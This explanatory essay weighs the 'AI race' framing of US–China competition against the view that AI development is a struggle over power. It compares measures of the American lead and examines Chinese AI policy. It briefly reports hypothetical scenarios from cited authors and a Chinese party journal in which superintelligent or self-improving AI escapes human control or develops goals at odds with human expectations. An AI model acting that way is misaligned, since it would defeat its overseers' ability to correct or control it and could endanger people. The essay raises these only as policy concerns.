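# AI development as a race between states or a struggle over power: how to judge the arguments on both sides

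## The two framings and the claims each one makes

Officials, companies and researchers describe the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) in two competing ways. In one, countries are racing to build and spread the most capable AI, with the United States and China in front, and the winner will be richer and safer than the rest. In the other, AI development is a struggle over power, in which a small number of companies and officials steer the technology, collect most of the gains and leave other people to bear the harms. The two descriptions come with policy advice that often conflicts.

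Both framings appear in the debate over a plan that the US government published in July 2025. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior officials wrote that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that to stay ahead it must free its companies from "bureaucratic red tape". The plan applies this argument to state laws, saying that federal agencies should consider a state's AI rules before awarding AI money, and give less where the rules might make the money less effective. The same day, the consumer group Public Citizen responded with *Trump's AI Action Plan Serves Big Tech, Not the American People*, which accuses the plan of making federal money depend on states scrapping their consumer protections, and of putting "corporate profits and geopolitical posturing" ahead of safety and accountability.

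To judge between these two statements, a reader needs to know whether state AI laws slow American developers at all, whether any delay would let China pull ahead, and what harm would follow if it did. The reader also needs to know who loses protection when a state drops a law to keep its funding. The officials' statement is milder than Public Citizen's paraphrase, because they added that Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. But the passage contains no test for telling a prudent law from a burdensome one.

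### Terms

The race framing describes AI development as a contest between states in which being ahead, or first, matters most. The power framing describes it as a political conflict, within countries as well as between them, over who controls the technology, its benefits and its harms. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence is Not a Race*, an essay written after a study tour in early 2026, states the power framing clearly. It argues that a race needs a single track, one finish line and a clear winner, and that AI has none of these. It describes AI as "a reorganization of power" over computing, technical standards, labour markets and the state's own capacity to govern.

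A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change with each major release. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed size threshold, and includes the software agents and robots that developers build on such models. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Regulators sometimes treat it as a rough sign of capability. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation essay, the European Union's AI Act has regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though the developer may rebut the presumption.

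Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. People disagree about what counts as AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and notes that many people expect AGI within a decade while a few hold that it has already arrived. A "race to AGI" therefore has a defined end only if the people discussing it agree on the threshold.

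### What the race argument has to show

Saying that a country must win does not yet support any particular measure. To get from the race framing to a policy, four premises have to hold:

1. A rival is running the same race.
2. Being ahead brings large and lasting gains.
3. The proposed policy adds to the lead.
4. The policy's costs are smaller than the gains.

A lead is how far one country is ahead of another on a stated measure, whether months, performance or amount of compute. If a speaker does not name the measure, nobody can check whether a policy increases the lead.

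The premise that American officials and companies most often take for granted is that China is a rival. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from comments that companies sent to the government before the Action Plan appeared. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", and Google wrote of a "global AI competition". But two countries can compete in AI without pursuing the same thing. If Chinese policy aims mainly at putting AI to work in industry, while American laboratories aim at AGI, then a rule that delays an American laboratory does not mean that China will reach AGI first. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, who calls the US–China race for global dominance largely a fiction, because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win.

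The claim about gains comes in a modest and an extreme version. The White House officials make the modest one, that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The extreme version depends on superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues set out the reasoning. Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation helps to build the next, and progress may speed up so sharply that superintelligence arrives soon after AGI. The country that gets there first might then hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently. How much a short delay matters depends heavily on which version is true. Avoiding a delay of a few months could justify almost any sacrifice if the first country to arrive gains lasting dominance, but the same delay would only lose a country some customers if the gains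 come from market share and standards.

Roggeveen, who directs the international security programme at the Lowy Institute in Australia, argues that the importance of coming first depends on two further questions. One is whether AI will be a weapon that surpasses even nuclear arms. The other is whether the United States and China are in a fight for survival, like the Second World War, or a contest for advantage, like the Cold War. He says it is less clear that coming second or third to the bomb made much difference in the Cold War.

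People who agree that the US has a rival in AI and that there is a prize to win have still chosen opposite policies for winning it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China to hold it back, while Trump's adviser David Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own.

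The Action Plan shows why the test has to apply to one measure at a time. It says the bottleneck today is not necessarily the supply of models but slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations. That supports the plan's proposals for diffusion, the spread of AI use through the economy, but gives much less support to the idea that developers must build new models faster. The plan also recommends deleting references to misinformation, climate change and diversity programmes from a federal guide to managing AI risk. It defends this on grounds of free speech and objectivity, but whatever the merits of the change, it is hard to see how it would widen a lead over China.

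The last premise depends on a comparison that speakers rarely quantify. President Trump said in September 2026 that AI was "going to be more good than bad, but by a lot", according to the Associated Press in *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). Rendall and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They take seriously the possibility that superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest, but they still oppose racing for it because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and humans might lose control of what they had built.

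Any estimate of a national gain also depends on whose losses are counted. A country can benefit from AI development while the people who bear the losses see little of the benefit, and the power argument starts from that possibility.

### What the power argument has to show

Critics of the race framing need three premises of their own:

1. Identifiable groups gain from the race framing.
2. The framing removes choices from political debate.
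3. The public and its representatives could choose differently without unacceptable danger from abroad.

The first claim is the easiest to support and the easiest to overrate. A few days before the White House released its plan, more than 90 labour, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups launched a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak, who direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, said that "Big Tech interests" had written the White House version. They spoke before it was published, so their charge rested on who had lobbied and who was drafting, and it only partly fits the final text. The plan's recommendations did include a review of consumer-protection investigations begun under the previous administration, in case these burdened AI companies. But they also included cheaper computing for academics and start-ups,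 government studies of AI's effect on jobs, and research on making AI systems easier to understand and control.

A company can also profit from a warning that is true, so showing who gains is a reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it can't replace that evidence. Supporters of the race use this kind of argument about power too. In September 2026, the head of the AI company Anthropic called for the industry to slow down. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sacks, who co-wrote the Action Plan, replied that this smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established firms from newer rivals.

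The claim about lost choices concerns depoliticisation, which means presenting a debatable choice as a necessity and so removing it from ordinary political debate. Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, gave a clear example when the plan came out by calling winning the AI race "non-negotiable" (White House, 2025). Kak told reporters on a call that whenever critics ask about jobs, air, water or children, the answer will be "But what about China?" (quoted in the AI Now Institute's *Trump's AI action plan to mix tech industry wishlist with culture war*).

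Securitisation is a stronger move: speakers present an issue as a threat to survival and so justify measures outside the normal rules. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 academic publications that used the phrase "AI cold war", along with major policy documents, and concluded that securitisation largely drives the narrative. The paper also reports the case for securitisation: most AI has both civilian and military uses, software is harder to contain than missiles, and several states are investing in military AI.

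Evidence that such language exists does not show that it works. In the same summer of 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to shield AI companies from state AI laws for ten years. The race framing was in wide use at the time, but it did not close off debate on that question.

Critics give the least support to their third premise, although their case depends on it. The coalition's launch statement, which the AI Now Institute published, lists "security for all" among its aims and does not mention China. McInerney, in *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, traces American talk of an AI arms race to older racist fears of Asia. She adds that she does not defend the Chinese state's policies, and that worries about its use of AI for surveillance and repression are urgent. But the origin of a fear does not show how large the danger is now. Some critics, whose work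 He and Heeks also survey, say that analysts exaggerate China's abilities. Their work comes closer to supporting the premise, provided that their measurements are recent.

### How both can be partly true

A rivalry between states can be real and also useful to the companies involved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* gives figures that support both framings. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Without military spending, this is not a full comparison of public and private money. Still, a few companies hold much of the American lead in AI, so a policy that widens it may strengthen both the country against China and those companies against everyone else. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation essay adds that this requires no conspiracy,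 because national security hawks and large technology firms often want the same things, such as fewer constraints and faster deployment, for different reasons.

He and Heeks found a small body of work that takes this middle position, accepting some of the security concerns as genuine but criticising how people use them. The two sides disagree about something narrower than their rhetoric suggests, which is whether giving up a given policy would put the country in serious danger. A critic who shows only that a company profits does not answer that question, and neither does an official who shows only that China is investing.

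### How the argument developed

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Foreign Policy (2018) reported that the goal included an AI industry worth $150 billion. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race from the plan.

Within months, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) published one of the first academic warnings about the language of racing, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They examined the risks of both an actual race and the race narrative, including an incentive to cut corners on safety and a higher risk of conflict. At that stage, they wrote that the talk of a race reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and states such as China had announced ambitious goals.

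In the United States, the race framing gained official backing in 2021 from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. The commission warned that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" and, as McInerney points out, also called the contest a competition of values. It recommended more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In 2024 another official body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, made AGI the goal and proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

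President Trump ordered work on the Action Plan in his first week back in office, in January 2025. According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research centre, the work took 180 days and produced 23 pages. Rubio, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote the plan. They grouped their proposals under three aims: to speed up innovation, to build data centres and the power supply for them, and to lead in international diplomacy and security. They compared the task to winning the space race. The comparison is loose because the moon landing ended that race, whereas Trump asks the country in his preface to "achieve and maintain" its dominance, a goal with no end date.

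By then each framing had settled defenders. In government, the most prominent holders of the race view are Trump and the officials who wrote the plan. House Speaker Mike Johnson shares it but accepts the need for some guardrails. Outside government, Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner have argued that free countries must reach the most powerful AI before their adversaries do. The AI Now Institute, Public Citizen and Senator Bernie Sanders hold the power view. In December 2026, Sanders urged colleagues in Congress to stand up to the lobbying of "Big Tech oligarchs" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). A writer for the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026) puts the power view most bluntly, arguing that the real AI race is between the public and the technology companies.

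The sides changed in September 2026. On the 12th Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI developers to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. All three companies had written of competition with China in their comments on the Action Plan the year before. The next day, shortly before China's president was due in Washington, Trump replied that the United States was ahead and should stay ahead, because "whoever wins AI wins". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that all three companies use, sided with Trump.

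## Which race is meant, and how a lead is measured

Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" without saying what there is to win. People who speak of "the AI race" may mean any of at least four contests: for military capability, for markets and productivity, for worldwide adoption of a country's technology and standards, and for the first superintelligence. Only the last has anything like a finish line. A country can lead in one contest and trail in another, so each needs its own measure.

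### Four contests

Winning the military contest would mean being able to defeat or deter the other side. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins". *The AI Race Isn't Real*, by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues in response that weapons developed in one country spread to others with the means to build them. A state could make its victory last only by using a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. The right measure of a lead in this contest is what armed forces can do with AI, which governments mostly keep secret. Public tests of how well models break into computer networks cover one part of it.

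In the economic contest, a country might win by selling the most AI or by using it most productively. A country may earn little from its models and still gain a lot from the factories and offices that use them. Revenue and market share measure sales, while the share of firms using AI and output per worker come closer to measuring productive use. According to the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen and Meg Rithmire, two Harvard researchers, argue that the American framing of AI as a race has obscured what the two countries are contesting, and that the spread of AI through the economy may matter more to the outcome than having the best model. This contest also has no end point, because there is no level of output at which growth stops mattering.

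A country would win the contest for adoption if others built on its models and chips and followed its technical standards. China's best models are mostly open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters so that anyone can download and run the models. The leading American models are closed, so customers can reach them only through the developer's service. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that users around the world, including in the United States, are increasingly adopting Chinese models. Downloads and the number of products built on a model are suitable measures of adoption, unlike scores on difficult exams. A single technical standard can fix how something is done for years, but developers can switch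 models whenever a better or cheaper one appears.

The contest for superintelligence is about reaching it first. Trump conflated it with the other contests at the United Nations in September 2026, when he said that whoever wins AI or "SI", his term for superintelligence, wins (Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* has the speech). To know who is ahead, one would have to compare the best models in each country, including unreleased ones, above all on their ability to do AI research, and the compute each country has for the next generation.

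A policy that helps in one contest can hurt in another. Chip sales to China win customers for American technology but help Chinese laboratories catch up in developing the most advanced AI, so supporters and opponents of the sales may each be right about the contest they have in mind.

### Whether the race has an end

Arbel and Tokson object that the AI race, unlike the space race that the Action Plan invokes, has no end point. They also argue that a lead will not last, because knowledge about AI spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months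 later. Laboratories also copy by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that speeding up may make rivals speed up too, instead of leaving them behind.

This argument depends more on how easily knowledge leaks than on the lack of a finish line, because two countries can compete without end while one of them stays ahead throughout. Arbel and Tokson themselves give two examples of lasting leads, in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Both leads have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can download. Frontier models need chips from such factories, so a country might lose its lead in models within months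 and keep its lead in chips for much longer. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is "worth having", and that a lasting one may come from chip design, advanced chipmaking, data centres and power supply.

A race without an end can still have high stakes. Navies have competed for generations without anyone winning, but a country that was behind when war broke out could still lose the war. Arbel and Tokson reply that governments also value leads in other industries, and weigh them against the harm of leaving those industries unregulated. Their objection therefore counts against the claim that winning justifies any sacrifice, but it doesn't show that a particular lead is worth little.

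Superintelligence is the hard case for Arbel and Tokson's argument that the AI race has no finish line. If self-improving AI gave the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, the race would have one. They reply that self-improvement would give a lasting lead only if its returns were exponential. They expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity as the bottlenecks, and think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

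That reply leaves out a complication. A country that follows the same path six months later stays six months behind, however fast progress speeds up or slows down, unless it copies from the leader or finds a shortcut. But if AI made research ten times faster, those six months would contain five years of progress at the old pace. Arbel and Tokson grant that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. Their main objection to racing for it is that nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe. This is a reason not to want to finish first, but it doesn't settle whether the race has a finish line.

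Other critics would keep the word "race" and change what kind of race it is. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, a German paper of 2025 on the "dangerous image" of an AI arms race, propose to speak of a geopolitical innovation race. They analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union and found four ways in which these do not fit an arms race:

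- Governments treat some gains as a rival's loss and others as gains that both sides can share.
- They present themselves as steering networks of companies, universities and public bodies, where an arms race would have states acting as single units.
- They pursue wealth and status as well as security.
- They mostly describe AI as a general technology for serving national interests, and only occasionally as a weapon.

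The proposal makes room for cooperation that the arms-race image tends to exclude, for example on international standards. Its evidence is limited, because strategy papers record what governments want others to believe as well as what they intend, and those that Schmid and colleagues cite date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT. Schmid and colleagues also acknowledge that the American state and American industry have moved closer together since 2025. Renaming the race doesn't resolve Arbel and Tokson's objection, since an innovation race needs a finish line too. The new name is more useful for describing the contests for markets and adoption than for describing the military one.

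### How large the American lead is

On 11 September 2026, Trump put the US lead over China at "a year" (ABP Live's *‘AI Could Kill Us...’: Trump Brushes Aside AI Doomsday Fears*). Fifteen days later, after a summit with China's president, he said it was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He did not say either time how he was measuring the lead.

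Testers who measure the lead in months usually take the best Chinese model, find when American models reached the same level, and count the time between. Epoch AI, a research group, does this for each day since 2023, using an index that combines many tests. By this method, the gap was widest in May 2024, at 14 months, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, made a similar comparison for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The model matched an American model from December 2025 overall and one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

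Other sources give scores or quantities. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reports scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports an analyst's figures from LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is the standard source on investment, and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* adds figures on robots. The compute figures come second-hand from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a December 2026 piece that argues against the idea that slowing down is too risky for America.

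The last three rows of the table compare open-weight models with closed ones, whatever their country. They draw on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Compared | Measure | Lead | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | Overall performance, Epoch's index | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) | December 2025 | Epoch AI |
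| US and China | Overall performance, CAISI's tests | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) | July 2026 | CAISI |
| US and China | Overall performance, dozens of tests | 6.5 months | December 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| US and China | Overall performance, Artificial Analysis index | 65 points against 47 | November 2026 | Ahmed |
| US and China | LiveBench score | 3% | October 2026 | The Business Times |
| US and China | Cyber capability, CAISI's tests | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) | July 2026 | CAISI |
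| US and China | Steps completed in a simulated 32-step network attack | 28.5 against 17 (Kimi K3) | July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| US and China | Total AI compute | About 16 times as much | December 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| US and China | Private AI investment | $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion | Calendar year 2025 | Stanford HAI |
| US and China | Use across the economy | No single figure: US companies lead in chatbot users, China in new industrial robots | 2024 (robots), December 2026 (users) | CIW, 80,000 Hours |
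| US and China | Trump's estimate, no measure given | 12 to 18 months | September 2026 | CBS News |
| Closed and open-weight | Overall performance, Epoch's index | 4 months on average since January | May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open-weight | Cyber capability, Epoch's index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open-weight | Cyber capability, AISI's tests | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |

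### Why the estimates differ

The size of a measured lead depends heavily on who picks the tests. When CAISI (2026) examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, the model was about two months behind the American frontier by its developer's own results and about eight months behind by CAISI's. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model solved 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100%. On a software test that CAISI had built and kept private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train their models towards public tests, deliberately or not, which is harder to do with tests they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found the same pattern, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. CAISI belongs to a government that says it is winning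 the race, and outsiders cannot check its private tests. But it committed to its set of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

The size of a measured lead also depends on how an index combines its tests. CAISI and Epoch both borrow from the statistics of school exams. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>). When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. Fitting this formula to all the results gives estimates of both abilities and difficulties, so a hard task that separates good models from very good ones can be more informative than an easy task that all of them solve. Artificial Analysis instead chooses the weights itself. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the independent commentator scaling01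 (2026) calculated that 58% of the Artificial Analysis index came from short coding problems and tasks for AI agents. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on that index and about five months behind on Epoch's. Artificial Analysis has since changed its method, so its November scores are not comparable with those from July.

Percentages make the gap look smallest. In its report on Stanford's index, MeriTalk, a site covering government technology, said that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. But on Epoch's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The 2.7% comes from Arena, a site where people compare two answers and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings, whose zero point is arbitrary, so a percentage of a rating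 means little. If the top rating is about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leading model about 56% of the time. That measures how similar the two models seem to ordinary users, not how long the weaker one would need to solve the problems that only the stronger one can solve.

The measured gap also depends on release dates. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so a gap measured backwards grows by a day each day until a new Chinese model appears, and then drops. AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap in cyber capabilities from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. It warned that this did not predict whether they would match the large jumps that two closed American models had made in April 2026.

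Comparisons of open-weight with closed models often stand in for comparisons of countries. Epoch AI explains that the two look alike because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, but they measure different things. AISI wants to know how long defenders have before anyone can run a dangerous capability without the developer's safeguards, and for that purpose an American open-weight model counts as much as a Chinese one. An argument about a national lead requires a comparison of countries, which must also include any closed Chinese models.

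The American advantage is far larger in compute and investment, which are inputs to AI development, than in the models themselves. According to 80,000 Hours, compute alone should put China about 13 months behind, twice the gap that tests find. A sixteenfold advantage in compute is four doublings, and each adds only a few months to the lead. The piece cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times the chips would. The investment figures leave out money from Chinese state funds. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that salaries at Chinese laboratories are only about an eighth of those at American ones, so a dollar buys more research there.

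Qian, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, argues that an advantage in other inputs should not count as a lead in itself. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power does not make up for missing chips. Arbel and Tokson give electricity more weight because it could give China an advantage in the long run. Both views can be right, since Qian is asking what could change during a short slowdown.

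The data are weakest on how widely AI is used across the economy, although this matters most for productivity. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month and ChatGPT more than twice as many each week, and that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. These figures show which companies sell well around the world, but not how far hospitals or factories in either country have put AI to work. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, as CIW notes, but many industrial robots use little AI.

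Trump's estimate of twelve to eighteen months is longer than any current lead in the table. It is easier to defend as a forecast of how long China will need to match today's best American model than as a measure of how long ago American models were as good as today's Chinese ones. In PolitiFact's *Is the U.S. ‘leading China by a lot’ in AI?*, from January 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment put the time China needs to catch up at 6 to 18 months. Extending the trend in Epoch's index, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would need 11 months, with a range of about 9 to 14, to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. The forecast gap is longer here because Mythos Preview was well ahead of the models before it. Unreleased models could add to the lead, since Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before its release. But forecasts of this kind assume that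 past trends continue, and eighteen months is at the upper end of even the generous ones.

A better measurement would not settle how large a lead the United States needs. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would allow the country to slow down, and none had a clear answer. David Sacks has argued that because America is only six to nine months ahead, "every month counts". Trump gave a much larger estimate while explaining why the country would not be "putting on brakes".

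## Is China running the same race?

When Trump refused to slow down, he assumed that China wants what the United States wants. Chinese leaders are competing in AI. They want factories, hospitals and offices to use it widely, and they want to stop depending on American chips. But most of the public evidence suggests that, as of late 2026, they are not trying to reach superintelligence first.

### What Chinese policy documents say

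The Chinese government's main AI programme is the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, named after the earlier Internet+ programme. It aims to use AI in every industry, above all to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. As Transformer points out, it mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its best-known target, as VandeHei (2026) describes it in *Inside China's mind on AI*, is to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030. According to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian-language summary of a Foreign Policy article, the 90% refers to the penetration of AI agents and smart devices, and it is unclear what that measures. If a phone with an AI assistant counts, the target is not very demanding.

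China's top economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in an article in the state newspaper People's Daily. Transformer concludes that Chinese policymakers treat AI less like a nuclear weapon than like a general-purpose technology, whose benefits come from using it widely. But steam had military uses too, and British steamships helped defeat China in the First Opium War. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a comment for the German research institute MERICS, that for Beijing AI is "unlike any other general-purpose technology".

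China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026, sets policy until 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. General AI appears in part of one sentence, which in EUCLERA's English translation says the government will encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The word "actively" seems to be the translator's, because the Chinese sentence quoted in the LessWrong forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* says only "explore".

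Analysts disagree about how much this clause means. *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, by the consultancy Trivium China, calls it the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, but adds that the cautious verb suggests Beijing is not convinced that building ever larger models is the only way to get there. One commenter on the LessWrong post objects that the Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and is closer to "general-purpose AI", which implies many uses and not necessarily human-level ability. Another replies that a five-year plan carries more weight than those earlier documents, because officials' promotions usually depend on its priorities. The most useful comparison is Johanna Costigan's in the DigiChina forum. She points out that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, leaves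 out general AI, so general AI looks like a long-term interest rather than an urgent goal.

Other passages of the plan are more ambitious, promising feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing clusters" and, under the heading of brain science, a "brain-inspired general intelligence system". Chorzempa finds military metaphors and calls to win the "strategic initiative" in the plan, and thinks it resembles the American Action Plan in treating AI as crucial to strategic competition. But the plan calls for seizing strategic advantages in the industrial uses of AI, and the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that Beijing prioritizes wide deployment over an exclusive focus on the frontier. The documents therefore support the claim that China is competing for productivity, technological independence and influence, but they offer little evidence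 that it has set out to build superintelligence first.

### What the state pays for

A government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably concentrate its best chips in one programme, since training frontier models takes so many of them. Transformer found no concerted move to do this in China. China has a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum that its purpose is to send work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments had rushed to build data centres, often without checking whether there was enough demand or electricity, and national planners now want more control over where new ones go. The network centralises the scheduling of compute but leaves the compute spread among many users. The very large clusters in the plan could change that if the government builds them and reserves them for one laboratory.

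China's state support for technology is large but spread widely. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan, roughly $500 billion, by the end of 2025, and some big banks were aiming for about 30% growth in lending to innovative companies. The finance ministry has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when public bodies compare bids. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips reportedly pay half as much for power. These figures, all from the DigiChina forum, cover far more than AI and leave out the state's industrial funds, so they don't measure government spending on frontier models, but they do show how the state tries to influence companies. Charles Sun of Yale writes that it makes it cheaper for firms to do what it wants, rather than telling them which models to build.

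In October 2026 China's Communist Party and cabinet issued new guidelines on advanced technology. *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that they promise more computing power and breakthroughs in AI theory, and call for a state-led "new nationwide system" to speed up work on important products. They also warn against "blind investment" and say that officials who cause major losses through it will be held accountable. That threat is hard to reconcile with a crash programme, in which a government accepts waste to move faster.

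China's chip policy is the closest it comes to a crash programme. The Five-Year Plan calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs" in integrated circuits and other technologies that China now buys abroad. The plan does not define these measures, but Trivium China found that a Communist Party journal had given American subsidies for chipmakers as an example. Companies are responding, and Alibaba's cloud business has shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips of its own design. China would need such chips to race to superintelligence, but it also needs them to run ordinary AI services, and American export controls gave it a strong reason to make its own. The chip drive is therefore weak evidence of what China is aiming for, although it will let China do more if its aims change.

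China is also a military competitor. Its 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and the Chinese company DJI has more than 70% of the world drone market, according to VandeHei. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that the military advantage may go to whichever side gets AI into its forces fastest, and that the American military can take over a year to certify a model. Little is public about what Chinese forces have deployed, but an official who wants more money for drone defences can still reasonably say that China is in a military AI race. The same evidence does not show that China is racing to superintelligence, because drones and targeting systems do not require it.

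### What Chinese companies want

The best evidence of a race to superintelligence comes from Chinese companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* counts Alibaba among the established companies that explicitly aim for superintelligence, and cites its chief executive's statement that AGI is now the company's primary objective.

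This kind of talk has become bolder in 2026. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". The extreme version of the race argument depends on this process. The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, and that this could change quickly.

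In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, also warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The warning could point towards caution or towards racing, because American supporters of racing also start from the belief that an intelligence explosion is possible.

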